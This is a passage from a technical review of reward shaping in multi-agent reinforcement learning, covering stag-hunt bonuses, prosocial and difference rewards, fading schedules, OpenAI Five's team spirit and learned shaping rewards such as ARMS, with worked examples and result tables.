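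These bounds describe the worst case, so a large bound means that harm is possible but not necessarily likely. Wu and Kang's group trained a single agent to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, with a penalty that grew with distance from a target. At γ = 0.99, the bound for their penalty would be about 7, although the goal is worth at most 1. Average success after two million steps was still higher with the penalty (98 per cent) than without it (90.5 per cent), over three runs each. In contrast, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports that bonuses that a language model wrote in a single attempt cut success in a small grid with lava from 64.4 to 38.2 per cent.

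### A bonus in the stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two agents each choose between a risky action that needs a partner and a safe one that doesn't.

| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If an agent believes that its partner will hunt stag with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so it chooses stag only if p exceeds 0.75.

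A permanent bonus of 1.5 for hunting stag, with or without a partner, raises the value of stag to 4p + 1.5, where p is the probability the agent assigns to its partner hunting stag. The agent now prefers stag whenever p is above 0.375. Both agents hunting stag and both hunting hare remain equilibria, but in the third equilibrium, where the agents randomise, the probability of hunting stag falls from 0.75 to 0.375.

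| Bonus for hunting stag | Belief above which stag is better | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | Both stag; both hare |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | Both stag; both hare |
| 3.5 | Stag is always better | Both stag |

With a bonus above 3, hunting stag alone is worth more than a hare, so the hare equilibrium disappears. Removing it does no harm in this game because the agents still end at an equilibrium of the original game.

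The lower threshold affects agents that are still learning. Suppose each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each agent chooses its best response and updates its belief after seeing what its partner does. If both beliefs start above the threshold, both agents hunt stag from the first round and never stop. This happens in 6 per cent of cases without the bonus and 39 per cent with a bonus of 1.5. If only one belief starts above the threshold, the outcome depends on how fast each agent learns.

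A bonus for the wrong action has the opposite effect, and just over 1 for hunting hare is enough to remove the stag equilibrium, whereas the bonus for hunting stag must exceed 3 to remove the hare equilibrium. If the agents receive the stag bonus only when both hunt stag, a bonus of 4 is needed to lower the threshold to 0.375, and no bonus removes the hare equilibrium, because hunting stag alone still earns nothing.

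A designer who knows the whole game can calculate the required reward change directly. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) starts from a two-player game's rewards and transition probabilities and a chosen pair of policies. It looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes this pair an equilibrium with a value in a chosen range. Designers usually turn to reinforcement learning because they lack this knowledge of the game, so the methods below need less of it.

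### Rewards that count the partner's payoff

A prosocial agent receives a weighted average of its own reward and its partner's:

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 0.5 it weights its own reward and its partner's equally. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked whether a designer who controls only one agent could improve the outcome for both by setting that agent's α.

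In the stag hunt above, being prosocial has the same effect on an agent's choice as a bonus of 3α for hunting stag. If the partner hunts stag, joining in raises the agent's own reward by 1 and the partner's by 4, a weighted gain of 1 + 3α. If the partner hunts hare, choosing stag lowers the agent's reward by 3 and leaves the partner's unchanged, a weighted loss of 3 − 3α. An agent with α = 0.5, like one with a bonus of 1.5, therefore prefers stag when it believes the probability that its partner will hunt stag is above 0.375.

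Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that a higher α in either agent enlarges the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. When α is high enough, learning is drawn only to joint hunting. In this table, that happens at α = 1, where the agent ignores its own reward. At α = 0.5, the value they used in their experiments, the hare equilibrium still exists, so any improvement comes from equilibrium selection.

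In one experiment, pairs of policy-gradient learners played a stag hunt with different penalties for hunting alone. Making one agent in the pair prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. With five agents, the effect depended on who played with whom. When four agents each played only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted stag, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when everyone played with everyone.

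Prosocial rewards failed in a game in which five agents each choose an effort level. Each agent earns a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. The group coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiple was high. A likely explanation is that when nobody makes any effort, an agent that raises its own effort lowers its own payoff without helping the others, because the lowest effort is still zero. A prosocial reward therefore gives it no reason to try.

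The approach also worked to varying degrees in four games with many states, including a version of Atari Pong that the agents learned from raw pixels. One prosocial agent was enough to help in a harvesting game where both agents do better if they let plants ripen. Having only one prosocial agent helped little in a grid game where a stag chases the nearer agent. During early exploration, the chased agent tends to meet the stag alone and learns to avoid it, even if that agent is prosocial. When both agents were prosocial, the other agent also had a reason to help the one being chased.

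Outside stag hunts, a prosocial reward can create a new equilibrium that is bad for the agent that receives it. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, an agent with α = 0.5 always prefers to cooperate. Against a defector, cooperating gives it a weighted reward of 2 and defecting gives it 1. Under the original reward, a selfish partner defects and earns 4, while the prosocial agent earns 0. The prosocial agent could get 1 by defecting too. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this kind of exploitation and add that counting other agents' rewards can make the learning signal noisier.

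Later methods let the agents influence each other's rewards directly. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, from 2020, gives each agent the ability to reward the others. In a 2024 method by Phan, agents send each other tokens that act as rewards, depending on how well they judge their own situation to be going. It achieved more cooperation than earlier methods of this type in three social dilemmas. (Phan's method is called MATE, like an unrelated one described below.)

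Other methods reward agents for equal outcomes. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found that such rewards can wrongly encourage defection when the agents differ in what they can earn. Their version accounts for each agent's range of possible rewards, and cooperation emerged faster in these unequal games.

### Trying many altered rewards

A designer who doesn't know which change to the rewards would help can also try many. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained agents on several versions of a game with randomly altered rewards and scored each resulting joint policy on the original game. They then trained the best joint policy further with the original reward.

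They first show how badly ordinary policy gradients can do in a stag hunt. A player gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and 1 if both hunt hare, but loses up to 100 for hunting stag alone. With the largest penalty, their theorem limits the chance of reaching the stag equilibrium to about 2 per cent from one random start and at most 18 per cent with ten restarts.

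Reward randomisation instead draws all four payoffs at random between −1 and 1 in each run. However large the original penalty is, the probability that both players learn to hunt stag in at least one of N runs is at least 1 − 0.6^N, or 99.4 per cent for ten runs. This guarantee depends on the game having only two actions, because a random payoff table then has a good chance of favouring stag. Tang and colleagues do not prove a similar guarantee for games with many states.

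The experiments covered two grid games and a simplified two-player version of the online game Agar.io. In one grid game, an agent loses 2 points for meeting a monster alone and gains 2 for an apple, while both agents gain 5 if they catch the monster together. Ordinary training settled on a worse strategy than the best one, in which the agents meet first and then move towards the monster together. Neither sharing the reward equally nor several exploration methods fixed this. Sampling different weights for the three events often produced cooperation, but not always the best strategy. With further training on the original reward, the method found that strategy every time.

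In Agar.io, cells grow by eating smaller ones, so a larger partner may eat its teammate. The table gives the average original reward over three runs.

| Training method | Losing mass costs reward | Losing mass costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward, many parallel runs | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Best policy from an altered reward | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| The same policy after further training on the original reward | 4.3 | 8.9 |

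In the first setting, altering the reward brought no improvement until the final stage. Tang and colleagues include this stage because a joint policy learned in an altered game may not be an equilibrium of the original game. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) similarly fades out its shaping reward so that the final policies are optimised for the true reward.

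### Paying each agent for its contribution

In a large team with a shared reward, an agent can hardly tell whether its own action helped. A difference reward gives agent i the team's score minus the score the team would have had without agent i's contribution:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

In practice, the second score often comes from replacing the agent's action with a default one. Take the coordination table with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0 as a team game and let B be agent 1's default action. Agent 1's difference rewards are then:

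| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 4 − 0 = 4 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Agent 1 still does better by 4 playing A when agent 2 plays A, and by 2 playing B when agent 2 plays B. The subtracted score depends only on agent 2's action, so it cancels when agent 1 compares its own actions. Difference rewards therefore preserve every equilibrium in a one-step team game. They are not potential-based, since a potential in a one-state game would subtract the same number from all four cells.

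*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the benefit with 100 agents that choose among five sections of a beach. A section with x agents adds x·e^(−x/7) to the team's score, and this amount is highest when x is 7. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a score of about 10.3. An even spread scores 5.7.

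When an eighth agent joins a section, the section is still worth 2.55. Joining therefore looks attractive to an agent rewarded with the value of its own section, although it lowers the team's score by about 0.02. The difference reward equals this change in the team's score, about −0.02. In the one-step version of the task, agents with difference rewards did best, followed by agents that all received the team's score. Agents that received the value of their own section did worst.

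### When the agent's action affects the subtracted score

Over several steps, the subtracted score can depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose rewards are undiscounted and agent 1 first decides whether to open a gate, with no immediate reward for either choice. If it opens the gate, its partner collects 10 on the next step, whatever agent 1 then does. If it leaves the gate shut, agent 1 can carry a crate, which earns the team 5.

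| Agent 1's first move | Team's score | Score with agent 1 idle on the second step | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Leave it shut | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The team does better with the gate open, but the difference reward favours leaving it shut. The scores in the second column are calculated with agent 1's action replaced only on the second step, so they still include the benefit of the gate it opened on the first. Subtracting them removes that benefit from agent 1's reward. Leaving the gate shut therefore becomes stable, even though agent 1 could open it and raise the original reward by 5.

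Devlin and colleagues acknowledge that difference rewards must change the equilibria in at least one task, because they are not potential-based. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, nevertheless argue that difference rewards summed over many steps leave the average update unchanged for policy-gradient learners. Their proof assumes that the sum of the subtracted terms does not depend on the agent's current action, but that sum includes terms from later states, which the action can influence.

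The problem is serious for the version Castellini and colleagues use, which subtracts the average score over the actions the agent's own policy might have chosen, rather than the score for a default action. At every step after the action being evaluated, the agent's expected score equals the subtracted average, so the expected difference reward is zero. On average, the update therefore reflects only the immediate effect of each action. In the gate example, the agent would on average get no signal about its first move. The method can still work well where each step's reward depends mainly on that step's actions, and in their experiments it outperformed other policy-gradient methods, particularly with more agents.

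A safe subtraction uses only what the agent's current action can't affect. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) both give the usual version of this condition, in which the subtracted term is a function of the current state. The COMA method meets the broader condition by comparing long-run values instead of immediate scores. It takes the Q-value of the joint action and subtracts the average Q-value over the agent's possible current actions, with the other agents' current actions held fixed. If the Q-value is 10 for opening the gate and 5 for leaving it shut, and the agent opens it half the time, the average is 7.5, so opening it receives 2.5 and leaving it shut receives −2.5. However, the agents must learn these Q-values, which is difficult in large teams.

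The same issue arises within a single round if the agents act in turn. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language models in which each model sees what earlier ones wrote. Holding the later models' answers fixed would miss how an early answer affects them. The method instead subtracts the team's expected score given only the earlier answers. It estimates this expected score by fitting a simple model of the team's score and simulating how later agents would respond. On Python coding tasks, it reduced regret (the shortfall in reward during training) by 61 per cent compared with giving every model the same team reward.

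### Combining difference rewards with potentials

Devlin and colleagues tested two ways of combining the methods. The first keeps the team's reward and uses the score the team would get without agent i as agent i's potential. Because this is potential-based shaping, it preserves the team game's equilibria. The potential depends on where the other agents are, but the designer doesn't have to write it by hand.

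The second combination adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward. This preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which may already differ from those of the team game. On the one-step beach task, a potential that directed particular agents to particular sections made learning settle 23.8 times faster than with difference rewards alone. In a 100-by-100 grid where four agents had to observe four scattered points, a potential that drew them away from the centre improved the final score by 196 per cent. Difference rewards alone had done worse in this grid than rewarding each agent for its own observations.

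A bad potential, which encouraged slightly overcrowded sections, still lowered the final score, both with the team's reward and with difference rewards. Devlin and colleagues recommend combining a potential with the team's reward where the guarantee matters, and with difference rewards where performance matters more.

### Keeping the bonus out of the final choice

A designer can also leave a biased bonus as it is and train a separate policy on it. *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) does this with a method called MATE (Multi-agent Task Ensemble). Each agent has one policy that learns from the original reward and one for each extra reward, called an assistance reward. At each step, a controller trained only on the original reward chooses which policy selects the action. All the policies learn from the experience that any of them produces, so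 a policy with frequent feedback can lead the agent to situations from which the others also learn.

Yang and colleagues tested MATE in a StarCraft battle where the agents control three marines against a scripted team. The original reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The assistance reward counts only the damage the agents deal, so it does not directly reward them for keeping their own marines alive.

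| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Win reward only | Too little feedback to learn a good policy |
| Damage reward only | Wins about as often as a coin flip |
| Damage and win rewards added, with or without weights | Wins about as often as a coin flip |
| Damage reward first, win reward later | The switch can destabilise learning |
| IRAT | Close to 100 per cent wins |
| MATE | Close to 100 per cent wins |

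MATE reached this level with two different learning algorithms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced IRAT in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. IRAT also gives each agent more than one policy. One learns from the agent's individual reward and the other from the team's, with limits on how far the two may differ. Both methods succeeded, which supports separating the objectives but does not show that a controller is necessary.

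The reason the damage reward failed is less clear. If total damage can't exceed the enemies' total health, only a win reaches the maximum, so an agent that discounts future reward only slightly would still have a reason to win. Discounting may have favoured quick damage over survival, or the agents may have settled on a poor strategy before finding a better one. The experiment does not show whether the damage reward changed which strategy was optimal or the agents failed to learn the optimal one.

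Yang and colleagues also state that MATE converges to the optimal policy with an algorithm such as tabular Q-learning, but they do not include a proof. The claim is plausible if one central learner sees the full state and keeps a Q-value for every joint action, because the team then behaves like a single agent in a stationary environment. Q-learning can then learn the original task from experience that other policies produced, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates.

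The claim does not extend to independent learners, because each learner's environment keeps changing. MATE adds another source of change, since the controller chooses among policies that are still learning.

Suppose the assistance reward leads both agents in the coordination table to play B early in training. Each agent's separate policy for the original reward then comes to prefer B, as happened with the Q-learners that started with B by chance, and the controller has no better policy to choose. The agents end at an equilibrium of the original game that gives them 2 each instead of 4. MATE keeps the assistance reward out of the controller's objective, but the experience that the reward produces can still determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

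## Shaping that changes or stops during training

The potentials and bonuses in the worked examples stayed the same throughout training. In practice, designers often revise them as the agents improve, or remove them once the agents can find the original reward without them. A potential can change during training without altering the equilibria, as long as the program pairs its values correctly. Removing a bonus restores the original reward, but the agents may keep the behaviour they learned from it.

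### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential depend on time as well as on the state:

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. Along a sequence of states, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁, t₁) − Φ(s₀, t₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂, t₂) − Φ(s₁, t₁)] + …

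The potential of s₁ appears once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves. Both terms use the value from time t₁, so they cancel. Only −Φ(s₀, t₀) remains, so the equilibria stay the same, as they do with a fixed potential. The earlier conditions on bounded potentials and episode endings still apply.

The program therefore has to store the potential it used when the agent arrived. In the three-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9, the middle cell has a potential of 1 and the bottom cell a potential of 2, so moving from the middle to the bottom brings a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Suppose the designer raises the bottom cell's potential to 5 while the agent is standing there. Leaving through the exit should bring −2, for a discounted total of 0.8 − 0.9 × 2 = −1, as before. If the program uses the new potential instead, leaving brings −5 and the total is −3.7. The extra −2.7 penalizes the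 agent for using the lower exit rather than the upper one.

The same mistake can occur when a learner stores past steps and later retrains on them, as many deep learning methods do. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored shaping rewards. Updating only the potential of the arrival state breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both potentials with the current function gives ordinary fixed-potential shaping, but the learner's problem then changes slightly each time the function is revised.

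Designers who want shaping to fade out often multiply the whole shaping reward by a weight w that falls during training. Bahrpeyma points out that the weight has to go inside the potential, which gives γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w′ is the weight when the agent arrives in s′. Multiplying the whole reward by w instead adds an excess of γ(w − w′)Φ(s′). With γ = 0.99 and a weight that falls by 0.001 per step, an agent in a state with a potential of 10 receives an extra 0.0099 per step. The excess disappears if the designer changes the weight only between episodes and sets the potential to zero at the end of each one. None of the scheduled methods in Bahrpeyma's comparison puts the weight inside the potential in this way.

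A changing potential is no longer equivalent to a set of starting Q-values, because those values can include only the potentials known at the start. Suppose α = 0.5 and the bottom cell's potential rises from 2 to 4 before the agent first goes there. The shaped learner's first step down earns 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, so its Q-value for that move rises by 1.3. An unshaped learner that started with the old potentials as its Q-values raises its value for the move by only 0.4. The two learners now differ in how strongly they prefer down to up, so they may explore differently. Devlin and Kudenko note that, as with different starting values, a single agent eventually overcomes the difference, but a group may end at a different joint policy.

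A test of the theorem used random potentials that never settle. In a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, a single agent received a new random potential for each state it entered. The potential lay between 0 and 50 in one version. In the other it lay between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, agents with either potential learned the shortest route, although more slowly than agents without shaping. This contradicted an earlier view that an agent cannot converge until its shaping reward does.

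Pairs of agents then played the coordination game with a safe reward of 5, and each agent drew its own random potentials. In one group, the potentials lay between 0 and 50 in every state. In the other, they lay between 35 and 50 in the mismatch state and between 0 and 15 elsewhere, so a mismatch always brought a large immediate reward. Both groups learned the best route more often than agents without shaping, and no pair in any group settled on mismatching.

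The potential drawn uniformly from 0 to 50 contained no information about the game, so its benefit must have come from how it disturbed learning. Devlin and Kudenko attribute the benefit to a change in how the agents explored. A random potential is therefore a useful control. If a designed potential does no better than a random one, its content probably did not cause the improvement.

### Turning any bonus into a potential

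It is often easier to say which actions deserve a bonus than to give every state a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that would accept any bonus B and learn a potential whose differences reproduce it. The potential depends on the action as well as the state, and it should satisfy

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a), or equivalently Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

The second form is the ordinary equation for Q-values when the reward is −B. The agent can therefore learn Φ alongside its own Q-values, starting from zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the shaping changed each Q-value only by the initial potential, which was zero, so the optimal policy would stay the same.

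Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the 2015 argument. From time t onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the current potential, not the initial one. The argument is therefore correct only for the agent's first action. Later, the potential has moved away from zero by different amounts for different actions, so it can change which action looks best.

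The problem is clearest once the agent has learned Φ accurately. Then −Φ(s, a) is the total bonus the agent can expect after taking action a, and the agent maximises the original reward plus the bonus. The method therefore reproduces the bonus and any bias in it. In a game, it could create or remove equilibria in the same way as a bonus the designer adds directly.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid of four cells with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3 and a misleading bonus of 1 for moves away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can earn 1 by entering it, or about 1.1 (1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …) by repeatedly stepping away and coming back. Agents using the 2015 method failed to learn the optimal policy, even with an initial exploration rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

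Adding the current potential back when the agent chooses an action corrects the error, but agents with this correction learned more slowly from a helpful bonus than agents with no help. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the potential keeps falling as the agent learns about a positive bonus. Suppose the potential for a helpful action was −0.5 when the agent last updated that action's Q-value, and is −0.9 now. The Q-value contains an increase of about 0.5, but the correction subtracts 0.9, so the action looks worse than it should.

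Their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the bonus out of the reward. The agent learns Q from the original reward and Φ separately, and chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The bonus influences what the agent tries early on, but the final choices depend only on Q.

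In the small grid, agents using PIES found the optimal policy despite the misleading bonus. With helpful bonuses, they learned faster than unaided agents in the small grid, in a 20-by-20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned the schedule separately for helpful and misleading bonuses. In the small grid, the best results came from fading out the misleading bonus over 5 episodes and the helpful one over 50. A designer who does not know whether a bonus is helpful cannot choose the schedule this way.

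*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2015 claim as evidence that dynamic potentials can safely embed arbitrary rewards, although its own method does not depend on it. In that method, a multimodal model compares the agents' camera images and judges which agent is contributing more. The resulting scores serve directly as time-varying potentials, with zero at terminal states. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review records the 2015 guarantee as incorrect.

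### What a withdrawn bonus leaves behind

A single agent that keeps exploring can recover from bad advice after the advice fades out. Agents in a game may have adapted to each other while the advice was active, and this can keep them from changing their behaviour.

In the stag hunt, hunting stag is the better choice for an agent that believes its partner will hunt stag with probability above 0.75. A bonus of 1.5 for hunting stag lowers this threshold to 0.375. Suppose both agents start with a belief of 0.5 and, after each round, move it a tenth of the way towards 1 if the partner hunted stag or towards 0 if the partner hunted hare. With the bonus, stag is at first worth 4 × 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.5, compared with 3 for hare, so both agents hunt stag and their beliefs rise. The table shows what happens if the designer then removes the bonus.

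| Rounds with the bonus | Belief when it ends | Value of stag without it | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.00 | Both hunt hare |
| 2 | 0.595 | 2.38 | Both hunt hare |
| 6 | 0.734 | 2.94 | Both hunt hare |
| 7 | 0.761 | 3.04 | Both hunt stag |

If the bonus ends after two rounds, when each agent's belief that the other will hunt stag is close to 0.6, both agents switch to hare. Each then sees the other hunt hare, so the beliefs fall towards zero. If the bonus ends after seven rounds, the beliefs have passed 0.75 and the agents continue to hunt stag. In every case, the agents finish training on the original reward and reach an equilibrium of the original game, so checking whether either could gain by switching would not reveal that the outcome depended on when the bonus ended.

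A schedule that works with one learning rate can fail if the designer changes that rate. If the agents move their beliefs by a twentieth instead of a tenth, seven rounds bring them only to 0.65 and they return to hare, so they would need 14 rounds.

Fading the bonus out can achieve the same result with a smaller total bonus. If the bonus falls in equal steps from 1.5 to zero over seven rounds, the agents still hunt stag throughout, because their beliefs rise fast enough to make up for the shrinking bonus. Each agent receives 6 in bonuses instead of 10.5. If the bonus falls to zero over six rounds, the agents return to hare, so fading does not shorten the time the agents need in this example.

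A harmful bonus can have an equally lasting effect. Suppose both agents start with a belief of 0.8, so they would hunt stag without a bonus. With a bonus of 1.5 for hunting hare, hare is worth 4.5 and stag only 3.2, so both hunt hare. After one round, both beliefs fall to 0.72, below the threshold, and the agents keep hunting hare even if the bonus is then removed.

### Fading rewards in large systems

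In 2017, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies with two or four legs in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The original reward was typically 1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss, which is of little use to an agent that cannot yet stand. They therefore added a dense reward for basic skills, such as standing and moving forward, and combined the two as

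r = αb + (1 − α)R

where b is the dense reward at each step and R is the contest reward, which the agents receive only at the end. The weight α fell linearly to zero over 500 training iterations, or 1,000 for the penalty kicks. The dense reward was therefore present for only about 10 to 15 per cent of a typical run.

For comparison, other agents trained with the sum of both rewards throughout. In 800-game matches at various points in training, the agents whose dense reward had faded out won clearly more often in both sumo and penalty kicks. The agents that kept the dense reward also needed more samples to learn. In sumo, they only stood and moved towards the centre of the ring. In penalty kicks, the goalkeeper learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

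The size of the standing reward helps explain this. A two-legged sumo wrestler received 5 per step for staying upright, before deductions for effort, impacts and distance from the centre, and the discount factor was 0.995. A draw carried a penalty of 1,000 for both wrestlers. Suppose an attack would end the bout at step 100, with an even chance of winning or losing. A wrestler that instead stayed upright until a draw at step 500 would collect the standing reward for 400 more steps, but would also receive the draw penalty.

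| Strategy | Contest reward only | With the standing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, with an even chance of winning | 0 | 394 |
| Stand until the draw | −82 | 837 |

With the contest reward alone, attacking is the better choice. The permanent standing reward makes it the worse one, mainly because an attack ends the bout early and cuts off that reward. In this example, fading out the dense standing reward makes attacking the better choice again.

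Bansal and colleagues also report that the agents could not learn from the contest reward alone, so the dense reward was necessary at first. They note that different random seeds often led to somewhat different behaviour. They compared only one fading schedule with no fading, so their experiment shows that removing the dense reward helped, but not whether removing it earlier or later would have led the agents to different strategies.

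*Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) describes training agents in three stages, each with a different reward, to play Lux, a game in which each side tries to own more city tiles than its opponent. The agents first received hand-written dense rewards. In the second stage, they received a reward only at the end of the game, based on the square root of the difference in city tiles. In the last stage, they received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

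The second stage can favour different behaviour from the last. A policy that wins half its games by 49 tiles and loses the rest by one tile has a higher average reward in the second stage than a policy that always wins by one tile. The policy that always wins is clearly better under the final reward. Agents that have learned to take such risks must unlearn this behaviour in the last stage.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, kept its shaping rewards throughout training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists a reward of 5 for winning and many smaller ones, such as 0.006 per unit of gold and −1 for a hero's death. OpenAI modelled these loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledged that that method's guarantees did not apply. Within each game, every reward except the one for winning or losing shrank by 40 per cent every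 ten minutes. OpenAI did this to stop the late game, when players are much more powerful, from dominating what the agents learned.

The part of the reward that OpenAI did change during training was "team spirit", τ, which determines how much the five heroes on a team share their rewards:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is hero i's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average. At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average. OpenAI wanted the heroes to act for the whole team (τ = 1), but started at τ = 0.3 to reduce noise early in training by making each hero's reward depend more on its own actions. OpenAI raised τ to 1.0 in the original run. In a later run called Rerun, the agents reached the original system's skill at τ = 0.8, before the planned increase to 1.0.

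Team spirit can change whether a hero should take a resource worth 2 to itself or leave it for a teammate who would gain 3.

| Team spirit | Hero's reward for taking it | Hero's reward for leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The team gains more if the hero leaves the resource, but the hero has an incentive to leave it only when τ exceeds about 0.91. At Rerun's final τ of 0.8, selfish choices such as taking the resource could still be stable. Rerun's high skill suggests that these choices did little harm in practice, though it does not show how often they occurred.

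OpenAI also ran a small experiment that trained agents with only the reward for winning or losing. They reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-coded opponent and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. They learned much more slowly than agents with the shaped reward and seemed to play worse early in the game, but they learned to coordinate fights later on. The experiment also differed from the shaped baseline in its time horizon, which was one hour instead of 180 seconds.

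OpenAI's experience with new actions gives some evidence on how fast to make changes during training. When it abruptly gave the agents control of an action that a script had previously handled, they used it badly at first. All the agents then adapted their strategies to games in which allies and opponents misused the action, and overall skill dropped significantly. OpenAI therefore introduced such changes in a growing share of the training games. If skill fell, it went back and increased the share more slowly. Abrupt changes of reward can cause similar trouble. In the StarCraft tests of MATE, switching from the damage reward to the win reward could destabilise learning.

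Recent work on schedules has focused on single agents. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 method by Wang and others in which a teacher program adjusts the weights of the extra rewards as the learner's ability changes. It outperformed hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in driving a physical vehicle off-road. With several agents, a schedule that follows performance could still remove a bonus too early. In the stag hunt, both agents hunt stag from the first round on, so their scores are equally good after two rounds and after seven. However, only after seven rounds will they keep hunting stag without the bonus.

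## Shaping rewards that are learned or written by a model

A designer who does not know which bonuses would help can let a program learn the shaping reward during training, or ask a language model to write it. A learned reward keeps changing because the program revises it to fit the agents' latest behaviour, so each agent has to adapt to the reward as well as to the other agents.

### Learning a reward from ranked behaviour

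*Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) introduces SORS, a method for a single agent. SORS uses the sparse original reward to rank stretches of behaviour, learns a dense reward that ranks them the same way, and trains the agent only on the learned reward. Memarian and colleagues did not use the learned reward as a potential because a potential is equivalent to setting the agent's starting value estimates, whose effect can wear off. In six simulated locomotion tasks with delayed rewards, agents learned faster with SORS than when they trained on the delayed reward.

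Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, extended the method to several agents. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents train on the current learned reward for a fixed period, with any standard algorithm, while the program stores segments of their behaviour, each 16 steps long.
2. The program draws pairs of segments and checks, for each agent, which segment earned more of the original reward.
3. It adjusts the learned reward so that the better segment also gets the higher learned total.
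4. The agents go back to training, now with the revised reward.

The third step minimises a loss. If R(A) and R(B) are the learned totals of two segments, the model's probability that A is better is

P(A better) = e^R(A) / ( e^R(A) + e^R(B) )

and the loss is −ln P when A did in fact earn more. Suppose A earned more, but the learned totals are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. The probability is then 0.43 and the loss 0.85. If training swaps the two totals, the probability rises to 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.55. (The formula printed in *ARMS* has the direction reversed. This is the version from SORS.)

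Abboud and Gal tested the method on path-finding in a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles. Each agent observes its surroundings and a planned route to its goal, and gets a new goal when it arrives. The original reward is 0.01 for each step onto a waypoint of the route. Abboud and Gal made this reward sparse by accumulating it and giving it out every 10, 20 or 30 steps. All agents shared one policy network and one reward network. The table gives the original reward that independent learners had collected by the end of training, averaged over ten runs. The potential in the fourth column is based on distance to the goal.

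| Agents | Delay in steps | No shaping | Potential-based shaping | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

With 16 agents, ARMS collected 1.4 times as much as unshaped training at a delay of 10 steps and 2.4 times as much at a delay of 30. It had no advantage when there was no delay.

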